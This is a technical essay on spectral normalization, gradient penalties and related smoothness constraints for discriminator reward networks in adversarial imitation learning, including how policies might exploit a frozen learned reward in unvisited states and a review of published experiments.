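Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, adds a bias and applies an activation function such as ReLU. The matrix stretches some directions more than others. For example, $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal, turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 1. These lengths are the matrix's singular values, and the largest is its spectral norm:

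$$\sigma(W)=\max_{h\neq 0}\frac{\|Wh\|}{\|h\|}.$$

The largest singular value of the weight matrix is the Lipschitz constant of multiplication by that matrix, measured in Euclidean distance. The bias shifts all outputs equally and doesn't affect the slope, which is why the normalization in *Discriminator optimal transport* (2019) leaves it unchanged. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) describes the relevant number as the highest eigenvalue, but that is a different quantity. For example, the only eigenvalue of the matrix with rows $(0,5)$ and $(0,0)$ is 0, yet the matrix stretches the vector $(0,1)$ to five times its length.

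Computing all singular values at every training step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate the largest by power iteration. Starting from a random vector $u$, one round computes

$$v\leftarrow\frac{W^{\top}u}{\|W^{\top}u\|},\qquad u\leftarrow\frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|},\qquad \hat\sigma=u^{\top}Wv.$$

Each round strengthens the part of the vector that lies along the direction the matrix stretches most. For $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and a starting vector with equal components, the estimate is 2.864 after one round and 2.998 after two. One round per training update is usually enough, because the weights change little between updates and each round can start from the last $u$.

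The estimate never exceeds the true value, so dividing by it can leave the layer slightly too steep. Dividing by 2.864 instead of 3, for example, gives a matrix with norm 1.05 rather than 1. Computing the norms exactly before freezing a reward network is worthwhile, since doing it once takes little time.

Spectral normalization divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, $\bar W=W/\sigma(W)$. This scales all singular values by the same factor, so $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(1,1/3)$. An older method, weight normalization, fixes the sum of the squared singular values. Under that constraint, a matrix stretches vectors the most when only one singular value is nonzero, and Miyato and colleagues argue that this leads discriminators to rely on too few features. Spectral normalization allows any number of singular values to equal 1.

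During training, the optimizer adjusts the original $W$, and the division is part of the network's computation. Let $V$ be the objective that the discriminator maximizes, $\delta$ the gradient of $V$ with respect to the layer's output $\bar Wh$, and $u_1,v_1$ the singular vectors that belong to $\sigma(W)$. Miyato and colleagues derive

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial W}=\frac{1}{\sigma(W)}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\delta h^{\top}]-\lambda\,u_1v_1^{\top}\Big),\qquad \lambda=\mathbb{E}[\delta^{\top}\bar Wh].$$

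The first term is the usual gradient. The number $\lambda$ is the rate at which $V$ would rise as the whole layer is scaled up. When $\lambda$ is positive, the second term reduces the largest singular value, which makes the others larger relative to it.

### The product bound and its looseness

If one function stretches distances by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two in sequence stretch them by at most 6. ReLU has constant 1, so for a plain ReLU network $f$ with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$,

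$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\le\sigma(W_1)\,\sigma(W_2)\cdots\sigma(W_L).$$

After normalization every factor is 1, and so is the bound.

The true slope can be much smaller than the product of the layers' spectral norms. Take $f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$ with $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and $W_2=(0,1)$. The norms are 3 and 1, so their product is 3. But the first layer triples only the first coordinate, which the second layer multiplies by zero, so $f(x)=\max(0,x_2)$ and the true slope is 1. Normalization turns $W_1$ into $\mathrm{diag}(1,1/3)$, which reduces the true slope to 1/3, although the limit allows 1. The gap grows with depth. Ten layers that alternate between $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,3)$ have a product of 59,049 and a true slope of 243, which normalization reduces to 1/243.

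Training can recover some of the lost slope. With $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(a,1)$ and $a>1$, the normalized network computes $\max(0,x_2)/a$. If a steeper output improves the objective, the second term of the gradient lowers $a$, and the slope reaches 1 when $a=1$. The factor of 1/3 therefore applies to one particular set of weights, and the same network could still learn the steeper function.

In other cases training cannot recover the lost slope. In the running one-dimensional example, the safe reward is $1-|x|$, which a network can compute as

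$$1-\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x).$$

The two hidden units have input weights $(1,-1)$ and output weights $(-1,-1)$. Each set has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2 although the slope is 1, and normalization flattens the reward to $1-|x|/2$. The reward $1+x$ needs only one hidden unit, since $\max(0,x+10)-9$ equals it for every $x$ above −10. Its product is 1, so normalization leaves it unchanged. The product bound is twice as strict for a reward that peaks at the expert's state as for one that keeps rising past it.

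If a network with one hidden ReLU layer has both norms at most 1 and fits both labels exactly, its reward cannot decrease anywhere. The reward must rise with slope exactly 1 between $x=-1$ and $x=0$. That slope is the sum of $a_iw_i$ over the units that are switched on there, where $w_i$ is a unit's input weight and $a_i$ its output weight. Both lists of weights have length at most 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum can reach 1 only if $a_i=w_i$ for every unit. Each unit then adds either $w_i^2$ or nothing to the slope at any $x$, so the slope is never negative. At $x=5$ the reward must lie between 1 and 6, so it is at least as high as at the expert's state.

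The network can represent $1-|x|$ again with a product limit of 2, so a stricter limit is not always safer. The proof covers only a single input, one hidden ReLU layer and an exact fit, and deeper networks may behave differently. But shallow discriminators are fairly common, and Orsini and colleagues got their best imitation scores in 2021 with a single hidden layer.

### A maximum rate of change everywhere

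Because normalization acts on the weights, the bound holds at every input, including those far from any data. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) lists this as an advantage over gradient penalties, which act only at the points where training applies them. We therefore know the learned reward's constant $L$ in the distance-based error bound before seeing which states the policy reaches.

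In unvisited states, spectral normalization only limits how fast the reward can change. The exploitable reward $1+x$ stays within that limit. Far from the data, a ReLU network follows a straight line whose slope may be anywhere between −1 and 1, so the reward can keep rising forever. Because $\sigma(W)$ is calculated from the weights alone, the method has no information about where the support of the demonstrations ends and cannot lower the reward specifically outside it.

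### Choices that change the constant

Knowing that a reward network uses spectral normalization is not enough to determine its Lipschitz constant, which depends heavily on the final layer. In a discriminator, the sigmoid function converts the raw output, the logit, into a probability. If every layer is normalized, the logits of two states at distance 1 can differ by at most 1. The widest symmetric split is 0.5 and −0.5, which gives probabilities of 62 and 38 percent. Probabilities of 95 and 5 percent would require the states to be at least 5.9 apart.

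An experimenter can avoid this by leaving the final layer unnormalized or multiplying the output by a constant. Miyato and colleagues also tried a version with a separate learned scale for each layer, and they report that it improved image generation. The bound is then the product of those scales, which may be 50 rather than 1. The experimenter can still compute it once the reward is frozen.

The limit also applies to inputs after any normalization, so the limit in physical units depends on how the inputs are scaled. In the 2021 experiments of Orsini and colleagues, input normalization often affected imitation scores more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. It helped in some environments and hurt in others, and in some, such as the simulated Ant robot, its effect depended strongly on the discriminator's regularizer. If the means and standard deviations used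 for normalization are updated from the policy's own data, the reward for a given physical state changes even when the weights do not, so freezing the reward requires freezing these statistics as well.

In networks that process images, the usual shortcut gives the wrong norm. A convolutional layer slides a small kernel of weights across the image. Miyato and colleagues reshape the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and normalize that matrix. They note that the layer's true norm depends on stride and padding but differs from the matrix's norm only by a fixed factor. That factor can be large. A 3-by-3 kernel of ones has norm 3 as a reshaped matrix, but it multiplies every interior pixel of a large uniform image by 9. After normalization, the layer can still stretch distances almost threefold, and four such layers could stretch them up to 81 times. This may not matter for stable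 image generation, where the factor is only one more scale to tune, but it invalidates an error bound that assumes $L=1$.

The bound must also include factors for components other than the weight matrices. Luo and colleagues give a constant of about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so three GELU layers raise the bound to about 1.44. A residual block adds its input to the output of an inner layer, so its bound is 1 plus the inner layer's constant. With a normalized inner layer, each block has a bound of 2, and ten blocks have a bound of 1,024. Self-attention, the central operation of transformer language models, has no finite constant over unbounded inputs, so normalizing the weight matrices of a transformer reward model does not limit its slope globally.

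The limit on the logit's slope carries over to some reward formulas but not others. Orsini and colleagues write the common formulas in terms of the logit $h$. The reward $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ equals $h$, and $-\ln(1-D)$ and $\ln D$ never change faster than $h$, so the same limit holds for all three. It does not hold for $-he^{h}$, which becomes arbitrarily steep as $h$ grows.

### Use in a planning system from 2025

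Spectral normalization is still used in adversarial imitation. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) train a discriminator on pairs of successive states and use its raw logit as the reward. They use a planner instead of a policy network. At every time step, the planner samples 512 action sequences, simulates each for ten steps, and scores it by the learned reward along the way plus a learned value for the final state. It then averages the sequences, giving more weight to the higher-scoring ones.

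Han and colleagues apply spectral normalization to the discriminator and write that it "appeared to have improved" training stability and performance. It made no noticeable difference on the value network. They describe their implementation choices as either well known or not rigorously studied for statistical significance, and they report no scores for an unnormalized discriminator. They made the observation while building the system, and it concerns imitation rather than exploitation of the learned reward.

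One of their experiments comes close to testing unvisited states. They trained a simulated car on four demonstrations of a drive from near the origin to a goal at $(10,10)$, then started it at random places in a 40-by-40-metre square. The planner reached the goal from many more starting points than a policy network trained by adversarial imitation. During this trial the planner was optimizing frozen reward and value networks outside the data, and the task's real reward was known. But Han and colleagues attribute the gain to planning, and they didn't vary the optimization pressure or compare normalized and unnormalized discriminators.

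A second experiment removed the value network, so the planner used only the discriminator. Cars that started facing the wrong way often drove around at random and never returned to the demonstrated route, because the discriminator gave them little signal to do so. A limit on slope permits a reward this flat, but because that comparison is missing, it is unclear whether normalization contributed to it.

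On a real robot car, the learned costs all fell between −0.022 and −0.018, whereas in simulation they ranged from −3 to 3. Han and colleagues interpret the narrow range as low confidence. The reward still mattered, because the planner divides costs by a temperature before it weights the action sequences. In their settings, the temperature starts at 1 and can fall to 0.00001. A cost difference of 0.004 hardly affects the weights at a temperature of 1, but at 0.00001 it almost completely determines which sequence the car follows.

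## How gradient penalties limit slope at sampled points

A gradient penalty, unlike spectral normalization, checks a reward network's slope only at particular inputs during training, and raises the loss where the slope differs from a target. In their 2020 imitation experiments, Blondé and colleagues train the discriminator on the loss

$$\ell_{\text{GP}}=\ell+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\zeta}\big[(\|\nabla_x D(x)\|-k)^2\big].$$

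Here $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, $x$ is a state and an action, and $\nabla_x D(x)$ lists how fast the output changes with each number in the input. The experimenter chooses the target slope $k$, the weight $\lambda$ and the distribution $\zeta$ from which to sample points. Gulrajani and colleagues introduced the penalty in 2017 for image generation, with $k=1$.

### The target and the weight

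The value $k=1$ comes from a theorem about a loss that compares the average scores of real and generated data. For that loss, the best discriminator has a slope of at most 1 along the lines that join the two kinds of data. The theorem does not cover the usual classification loss, which Blondé and colleagues use, so $k=1$ is only a convention there.

The formula above is two-sided, meaning it penalizes slopes below $k$ as well as above. A one-sided version uses $\max(0,\|\nabla_x D\|-k)^2$, which matches the definition of a Lipschitz limit because it penalizes only slopes above $k$. The two versions can favor very different functions. In the running example, with the penalty applied directly to the reward and $k=3$, the reward $1+x$ has slope 1 and gets a two-sided penalty of $10\,(1-3)^2=40$ when $\lambda=10$. A zigzag that climbs with slope 3 for two thirds of the way from $-1$ to $0$ and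 falls with slope $-3$ for the rest also fits both labels, but its two-sided penalty is zero. The one-sided penalty is zero for both functions.

Even with $k=1$, the two-sided version penalizes rewards that level off. The function $1-\max(0,-x)$ is flat to the right of the expert's state, so a policy gains nothing by going there, but the function incurs the full penalty of $\lambda$ at any point sampled in that region, while $1+x$ incurs none. Blondé and colleagues found similar imitation scores with both versions and kept the two-sided one. We can't tell from those scores which version is safer once the reward is frozen.

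With $k=0$ the penalty charges for any slope at all. Suppose the reward network minimizes the squared errors on the two labels plus $\lambda$ times the average squared slope between them. The best slope is then

$$s=\frac{1}{1+2\lambda},$$

which is 0.83 for $\lambda=0.1$ but only 0.05 for $\lambda=10$. With $k=1$ the best slope is 1 for every $\lambda$, because that is the slope the labels require. This fits what Blondé and colleagues saw when they varied both numbers: with $k=0$ the agent learned poorly unless $\lambda$ was very small, whereas with $k=1$ a small $\lambda$ made the results worse. Shrinking a reward does not by itself change which policy is best, so the damage must come from something else in the training. One candidate is survival bias, since a discriminator that outputs about 0.5 everywhere pays $-\log(1-0.5)\approx 0.69$ for every step.

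Whatever the target, the limit is soft, so the slope can exceed $k$. In the earlier variant of the example, the comparison state is a fall at $x=0.1$, and fitting the labels exactly requires a slope of 10. With $k=1$, the same calculation gives a slope of 1.004 for $\lambda=10$, 4 for $\lambda=0.01$ and 8.5 for $\lambda=0.001$. Therefore, $k$ alone does not determine how steep the trained network is, even at the sampled points.

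### Differentiating a gradient

The penalty contains the derivative of $D$ with respect to its input, and training requires differentiating the penalty with respect to the weights. The software runs the network forward, runs it backward to compute $\nabla_x D$ at each sampled point, and then differentiates through both passes. This takes extra time and memory, which matters most for networks that take images as input.

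In a ReLU network with a linear output, a single unit $a\max(0,wx+b)$ has slope $aw$ where it is on and slope 0 where it is off. The derivative of either slope with respect to $b$ is zero, so the penalty can change how steep a piece of the function is but gives no signal about where the piece should begin. A unit that is off at every sampled point gets no signal at all. For example, neither the two labels nor a penalty between them will change the unit $9\max(0,x-2)$.

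Adding noise to the inputs is a cheaper way to get a similar effect. If $\xi$ is small random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then for a one-dimensional input

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x+\xi))^2\big]\approx (y-f)^2+\sigma^2\big[(f')^2-(y-f)f''\big],$$

with $f$ and its derivatives taken at $x$. Once the network fits the label $y$, only $\sigma^2(f')^2$ remains, which is a gradient penalty with $k=0$ and weight $\sigma^2$. Blondé and colleagues derive the general version to explain a common trick in training value networks, where noise on the action smooths the estimated value. Applied to a reward network, it amounts to assuming that states close to a data point deserve the same reward as the data point.

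### Where the penalty looks

In adversarial imitation, the sampled points usually lie on line segments between expert data and policy data. The training algorithm picks one example from each, draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and computes the slope at $u\,x_{\text{policy}}+(1-u)\,x_{\text{expert}}$. Blondé and colleagues draw the policy example from a replay buffer, which stores the policy's recent experience.

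In the running example, the segment runs only from $x=-1$ to $x=0$. Suppose a reward equals $1+x$ up to $x=2$ and has slope 10 beyond that. It rises from 3 at $x=2$ to 33 at $x=5$, but with $k=1$ its penalty is zero because its slope on the segment is exactly 1. The penalty affects the steep region only if the policy moves there and training continues. The table gives the average penalty on this reward, with $k=1$ and $\lambda=10$, for several ways of choosing the points. The noise has variance 10, the value Blondé and colleagues used in their experiments.

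| Points drawn from | Policy data at $x=-1$ | Policy data at $x=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Segments between expert and policy | 0 | 486 |
| Expert data only | 0 | 0 |
| Policy data only | 0 | 810 |
| Expert data plus noise | 213 | 213 |
| Policy data plus noise | 139 | 671 |

In offline inverse reinforcement learning, only the first column is available, because the policy cannot be run to find out that it goes to $x=5$. Wide noise samples the steep part in advance, but only because the example has one dimension, where the noise must pass through $x=3$ or $x=4$. The reward $1+x$ has slope 1 everywhere, so its penalty is zero for any choice of points, and it still leads the policy to $x=5$.

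Sampling only at the data points also misses a reward that is flat around each point and jumps in between. Sampling along the segments between points fixes this, because the jump must occur there. Unlike the other choices, penalizing expert data alone with $k=0$ pushes the slope at the expert's state toward zero. The function $1+x$ then incurs a penalty, and the network may instead fit $1-x^2$, which peaks at that state. But $1-x^2+x^2(x+1)$ also fits both labels and has zero slope at $x=0$, and it reaches 126 at $x=5$. Zero slope at the expert's state therefore removes the immediate pull to one side but doesn't determine the values further out.

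With more than one dimension, a reward can also rise to the side of a segment. Suppose the two labeled states are at $(-1,0)$ and $(0,0)$, and the reward is $1+x+10y^2$. On the segment between them $y$ is zero, so the gradient is $(1,0)$ and the penalty is zero. But the reward is 91 at $(0,3)$, three units from the expert at $(0,0)$.

Real observations have hundreds of dimensions, and users of the segment penalty must assume that interpolated points represent the rest of the space. Xu and Karamouzas (2021), in *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control*, train simulated human figures to copy motion-capture clips, with $k=1$ and $\lambda=10$. They describe the interpolated points as emulating all possible samples of valid observations, but their observations make that doubtful. Each observation uses 525 numbers to record the position and orientation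 of 15 body parts over five frames. Each orientation is a quaternion, a list of four numbers whose squares add up to 1. Halfway between two orientations that differ by half a turn, the interpolated list has length 0.71 instead of 1, so it doesn't describe an orientation. The penalty is therefore sometimes applied to inputs that no figure could produce, while a pose unlike either the clip or the figure's past attempts may never be near a sampled point.

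### Segments against noise in experiments

Blondé and colleagues compared three choices of $\zeta$ on simulated robots, each with $k=1$ and $\lambda=10$: the segments, noise around expert data (called DRAGAN in image generation), and noise around the policy's data, which they introduced for symmetry and named NAGARD. In almost every task, the agent imitated better with any of the three than with no penalty. The segments generally gave the highest task scores, except in the easiest task. The noise variants' scores became unstable late in training on two robots, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

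Their explanation is that segments smooth the reward along the path from the policy to the expert, so the agent finds gradually rising rewards on the way. As the agent improves, the segments shorten and the penalty concentrates on the remaining gap. The noise stays the same size, so late in training it mostly samples places the agent has no reason to visit. The two noise variants behaved almost identically, which the researchers attribute to noise so wide that the two clouds of points overlap.

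Walker2d has 17 state numbers and 6 action numbers, and adding noise of variance 10 to each moves a point by about 15 units on average. Blondé and colleagues note that observations in these tasks normally stay between $-5$ and $5$. If every state number started in the middle of that range, all 17 would stay inside it for only about one noisy point in eight. The experiment therefore compared segments against very wide noise, and narrower noise might have done better.

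The ranking may not hold for unvisited states. The argument for segments is that they apply the penalty where the agent is heading during joint training. A policy that exploits a frozen reward moves toward other states, which the segments don't cover. The experiments measured task scores while the discriminator was still learning, so they don't show which choice makes the reward safer once it is frozen.

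Blondé and colleagues also checked whether the slope limit held at the state-action pairs that the policy actually reached. They scored each pair by

$$\exp\!\big(-\max(0,\|\nabla_x D\|-k)^2\big),$$

which is 1 if the limit holds and 0.37 if the slope exceeds it by 1. With segments the score stayed close to 1. With noise it settled between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the task, and without a penalty it was near 0. The weight mattered as well: with segments, $\lambda=10$ kept the score at 1, while $\lambda=0.001$ mostly left it near 0. A discriminator evidently does not become smooth on its own, and a penalty spread over a large region may fail to make it smooth where the policy goes.

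(The paper's appendix gives spectral normalization of every discriminator layer as the default setting. It presumably did not apply here. Full normalization would keep the slope of $D$ below about one quarter, and every variant would have scored 1.)

The score with segments is high because one end of every segment comes from the policy's own recent experience. A second policy trained later against the frozen discriminator would take a route where training had sampled no such points. Measuring the slope along the new route would show where the limit fails, but it would not establish the distance-based error bound, which requires the limit to hold all the way from that route back to the data.

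### Worst-case changes within a small radius

A slope at a single point misses a cliff that begins slightly further on. Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, therefore look for the worst change in a small neighbourhood. For every expert and policy sample in the training batch, they penalize

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\big|D(s+\delta,a)-D(s,a)\big|,$$

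where $\delta$ is a change to the state and $\rho$ is the radius. The action stays fixed. If $D$ is smooth and $\rho$ is small, this is roughly $\rho$ times the slope with respect to the state, so the method resembles a gradient penalty with $k=0$ and without the square.

At larger radii, the gradient penalty and the worst-case penalty can differ. Suppose the reward equals $1+x$ up to $x=0.5$ and has slope 10 beyond. At the expert's state, $x=0$, the slope is 1, so a gradient penalty evaluated there with $k=1$ is zero. Within a radius of 1, however, the reward rises from 1 to 6.5, and the worst-case penalty penalizes this difference of 5.5. If the slope instead changes at $x=2$, the change lies outside the radius, and the worst-case penalty is the same as for $1+x$.

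Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation, so Memarian and colleagues approximate it with ten steps of gradient ascent, pulling $\delta$ back whenever it leaves the allowed radius. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass. They then treat $\delta$ as fixed during training, which avoids differentiating a gradient. The search may miss the worst direction, so the penalty can underestimate the true maximum change and does not guarantee a limit even inside the radius.

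To test the resulting policies for robustness to faulty sensors, they added random noise to the policies' observations after 15 million training steps on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Policies trained with the penalized discriminator kept higher scores than those from ordinary adversarial imitation and those from a variant that fed noisy observations to the discriminator during training. Their actions also changed less when the observation changed slightly, which is consistent with their higher scores. In a second set of experiments, which measured perturbations by the largest change in any coordinate instead of Euclidean distance, the discriminator penalty did not improve robustness in one of the three tasks.

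These results show that a smoother discriminator can lead to a steadier policy. They provide little evidence about exploitation, because the test used only the finished policy, without optimizing it further against the discriminator. Sensor noise also differs from leaving the support of the training data. Noise gives a robot a slightly wrong reading of its state, whereas an exploiting policy reads its state correctly and moves to states where the reward is wrong.

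### How the reward formula can undo the limit

Most of these penalties act on the discriminator, but the policy maximizes a reward computed from the discriminator's output. If $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that its input is expert data, the reward $-\log(1-D)$ can be far steeper than $D$ where $D$ is near 1, and the reward $\log D$ can be far steeper than $D$ where $D$ is near 0.

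(Papers differ on what $D$ stands for. Memarian and colleagues use it for the probability of policy data, which swaps the two cases. In Blondé and colleagues the printed loss swaps the labels relative to the text, so anyone copying it should check the sign.)

With $-\log(1-D)$, the reward can rise sharply over a short distance even when the slope of $D$ is limited. If $D=0.5$ at the expert's state and rises with slope 1, it reaches 0.99 after less than half a unit, and the reward goes from 0.69 to 4.61. If the slope limit is $k$ and $D$ starts at $D_0$, the limit allows the reward to grow without bound as the distance approaches $(1-D_0)/k$. The experimenter can prevent this by penalizing the slope of the logit instead.

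Blondé and colleagues consider $\log D$ the worse choice because it is steep when $D$ is near 0, as it is for an untrained agent. If the slope of $D$ is limited to $k$, the slope of $\log D$ at $D=0.01$ can be $100k$, while that of $-\log(1-D)$ is at most $1.01k$. With $\log D$, the reward can therefore vary sharply between nearby inputs early in training, when the agent has learned least. They give this as the reason $-\log(1-D)$ led to better imitation in their experiments.

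The experiment does not isolate that cause, because it compared $-\log(1-D)$ with the sum $\log D-\log(1-D)$, not with $\log D$ alone. The sum is steep near $D=0$, but it can also be negative, whereas $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive and so rewards the agent for staying alive. The gap between the two was smaller in HalfCheetah, the one task in which an agent cannot end the episode early, which suggests that the sign of the reward accounts for at least part of the gap.

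For a frozen reward, the preference may well reverse in favor of $\log D$. Policies exploit errors that make the reward too high, and $-\log(1-D)$ is steep where it is high and has no maximum. The reward $\log D$ is steep where it is low, in states that a maximizing policy avoids, and it can never exceed 0. If the expert's state has $D=0.5$, and hence a reward of $-0.69$, no unvisited state's reward can exceed that by more than 0.69 per step. The drawback of $\log D$ is the survival bias of a reward that is always negative.

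Xu and Karamouzas avoid the logarithm. They train 32 discriminators to output scores, clip each score to between $-1$ and $1$, and use the average as the reward. Clipping and averaging never make a function steeper, so a slope limit on the discriminators also holds for the reward. The ceiling may matter more than the slope limit. In the running example, clipping the reward at 1 makes $1+x$ stay at 1 everywhere to the right of the expert, so a policy neither gains nor loses reward by walking to $x=5$.

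This protection depends on the expert scoring close to the ceiling. If expert and policy data are only 0.4 units apart and the slope is at most 1, their scores can differ by at most 0.4. The expert might then score 0.2 and the policy $-0.2$, so an unvisited state could score 0.8 more than the expert.

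## What smoothness constraints achieved in experiments

Most of the evidence that a smoother discriminator helps comes from two studies of adversarial imitation, whose results differ on how much it matters. Blondé and colleagues (2020, revised until 2023) found that their agents learned almost nothing without a gradient penalty and came close to the expert with one. Orsini and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents and got excellent results on several of the same tasks without any explicit regularizer. Both studies measured imitation while the discriminator kept training. Tests with a frozen reward are much rarer, and the closest one, from 2026, smooths the policy's objective and does not change the reward model.

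### Off-policy imitation with and without a penalty

Blondé and colleagues used simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine, with tasks ranging from balancing a double pendulum to making the Humanoid robot walk. Each agent received every twentieth step of 10 demonstrations from an expert policy, each about 1,000 steps long, for a total of about 500 state-action pairs. A discriminator could easily memorize that many points on Humanoid, where each pair consists of 393 numbers.

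The learning algorithm was off-policy, so it reused past experience from the replay buffer for many updates. It trained a policy, a discriminator and a critic network that estimates the action value. Each run lasted 12 or 48 hours and used 16 parallel workers that averaged their gradients. The researchers repeated every experiment with 5 base seeds and counted this as 80 seeds. But the workers in a run share one set of weights, so each method has only five independent outcomes. The shaded bands in the plots cover only half a standard deviation on either side of the mean.

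Without a penalty, the agents collected barely any reward in 12 hours. Spectral normalization alone helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped considerably more, but the agents stayed far below the expert. With the gradient penalty, they came close to the expert's return and did much better than the unpenalized agents in every task except the double pendulum, the easiest. Adding label smoothing to the penalty made almost no further improvement. Since all runs had a fixed duration, the extra computation for the penalty was, if anything, a disadvantage.

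The weak result for spectral normalization casts some doubt on the view that smoothness made the difference. Full normalization keeps the discriminator's slope below about one quarter everywhere, whereas the gradient penalty only aimed for a slope of 1 at sampled points. So the agents with spectral normalization presumably had the smoother reward and still failed. The failure probably had to do with the earlier study's other settings, such as the learning rate or the scale of the inputs, rather than with a limit so strict that it left too little difference between expert and policy data. Orsini and colleagues also held every weight matrix to a norm of 1, and spectral normalization came out best in their experiments.

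Blondé and colleagues repeated the comparison with an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's latest experience. With this algorithm, the agents reached peak performance even without the penalty, and did so sooner without it on Ant and HalfCheetah. The penalty still sped up learning on Hopper and Walker2d, and it gave the best result on Humanoid.

They attribute the difference to bootstrapping, in which the off-policy critic learns from its own estimates. The critic's target for a state-action pair is the reward plus the discounted value it currently assigns to the next pair. A discriminator that has memorized the expert data gives high rewards at those points and low rewards right next to them. The critic learns these spikes, the policy moves toward them, and the critic then uses its distorted values as targets for other states. An on-policy agent instead adds up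 the learned rewards over long stretches of experience, so a single spike has less effect.

This account is plausible, but the algorithms compared differ in more than bootstrapping. The off-policy discriminator trains against a mixture of old policies, while the on-policy one trains against the current policy. Unlike standard on-policy algorithms, the off-policy algorithm also updates the policy by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action, so the critic's local steepness directly affects the update.

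### Whether meeting the limit predicts the score

The penalty might work for reasons unrelated to smoothness, so Blondé and colleagues checked whether agents do better when the slope limit holds at the state-action pairs they visit. They varied where the penalty applies and, separately, its weight, in five steps from 0.001 to 10. For each setting, they compared the return with the score for meeting the limit, which is 1 where the limit holds. Settings with low, intermediate and high scores had low, intermediate and high returns, respectively. They call this a strong correlation and conclude that each quantity predicts the other well.

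They base this on comparing two sets of plots and report no correlation coefficient. The comparison also doesn't show whether smoothness caused the returns. A larger penalty weight lowers the slope, but it also holds back the discriminator in general, for instance by slowing its memorization of the expert data. Either effect could raise the return. The return may also partly determine the score, because the penalized segments shorten as the agent improves.

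Some of their other results don't fit the pattern. With a target slope of 0, the agents mostly learned poorly, although a nearly flat discriminator would have scored high. The agents with spectral normalization probably don't fit it either. Conversely, the on-policy agents did well on Ant and HalfCheetah without any penalty. Nobody measured the slopes of their discriminators, but the unpenalized off-policy discriminators had exceeded the limit nearly everywhere, so it's unlikely that the on-policy ones all stayed within it.

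The correlation holds for one algorithm, with a target slope of 1. In that setting, it supports the researchers' choice of penalty and weight.

### Half a million agents

Blondé and colleagues tested the penalty with essentially one configuration of the other settings. Orsini and colleagues chose each agent's settings at random. Their first sweep covered more than 120,000 agents and varied 57 settings. They then dropped the clearly poor options and ran a second sweep of more than 250,000 agents over 43 settings, on which they based most of their conclusions.

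Five of the ten tasks involved the usual walking and running robots, and the other five involved a simulated five-fingered hand that had to align a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and the hammer each counted as two tasks, one with demonstrations from a trained policy and one with demonstrations from a human operator. Each of the ten tasks came with 11 demonstrations, again keeping only every twentieth step.

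An agent's score was its average true return over ten evaluations spread across training, rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. Agents that learn quickly therefore score higher than slower ones that end up equally good. For each regularizer, the researchers report the 95th percentile of these scores, which is roughly the expected score of the best of 13 random configurations.

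By this measure spectral normalization was the best regularizer overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse and performed about equally well. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and weight decay pulls the weights toward zero. Both are standard in supervised learning, but Orsini and colleagues had not seen either used in adversarial imitation before. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels, also came close, according to the summary of the study that Blondé and colleagues added to their own paper. Choosing the best settings for each regularizer did not change the ranking.

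To check the result, Orsini and colleagues took the best value of each setting and trained 30 agents per regularizer. They picked the best discriminator learning rate and input normalization separately for each regularizer and task. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the regularizers gave little or no improvement, and agents trained without one performed excellently. Regularization helped more on Humanoid and the simulated hand tasks, and most with human demonstrations. The researchers suspect that a discriminator overfits more easily to a person's quirks than to a trained policy's.

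The discriminator learning rate explains much of the disagreement with the earlier study. Without a regularizer, the best rate was 0.000001, between 100 and 300 times lower than the best rate for the agent. With spectral normalization, the gradient penalty, dropout or weight decay, the rate made little difference. A discriminator that learns this slowly has less opportunity to memorize the expert data before the policy changes, so a low rate can partly replace a regularizer. If an experiment removes the penalty while keeping the rate fixed at a higher value, the penalty will appear essential.

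The claim that off-policy imitation needs a Lipschitz constraint is too strong in general. Blondé and colleagues limit it to their own computational setting, and it may be good practical advice for someone who can do only a few training runs. This is because the penalty makes the result less dependent on a learning rate that would otherwise need careful tuning. However, the best settings for the penalty itself varied. Orsini and colleagues got the best overall results with a weight of 1 instead of 10. A target slope of 1 was slightly better in most tasks, but 0 was much better for the hammer task with human demonstrations.

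In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also encourage smoothness, though less directly. They cite a result that dropout with rate $r$ multiplies the Lipschitz constant of each layer by $1-r$. The larger study found that a rate of 75 percent worked best for hidden layers, which makes the factor one quarter. But the weights can grow to compensate, so the result alone doesn't establish that the trained network has a small slope. Neither study measured the slopes of discriminators trained with dropout, which would settle the question. The claim also becomes hard to test if every regularizer that works counts as a smoothness constraint. Either way, the agents without a regularizer remain a problem for the claim, unless the low learning rate kept their discriminators smooth, which is possible but wasn't measured.

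### Why neither study isolates exploitation

Neither study can show whether smoothness curbs exploitation, because the discriminator keeps training and corrects the reward where the policy goes. Orsini and colleagues found that the replay buffer for the policy's examples should be as large as possible, and that in most tasks it was better never to delete anything from it. A discriminator trained this way has counterexamples from everywhere the policy has been. A good final score could come from those counterexamples, from the smoothness constraint or from both.

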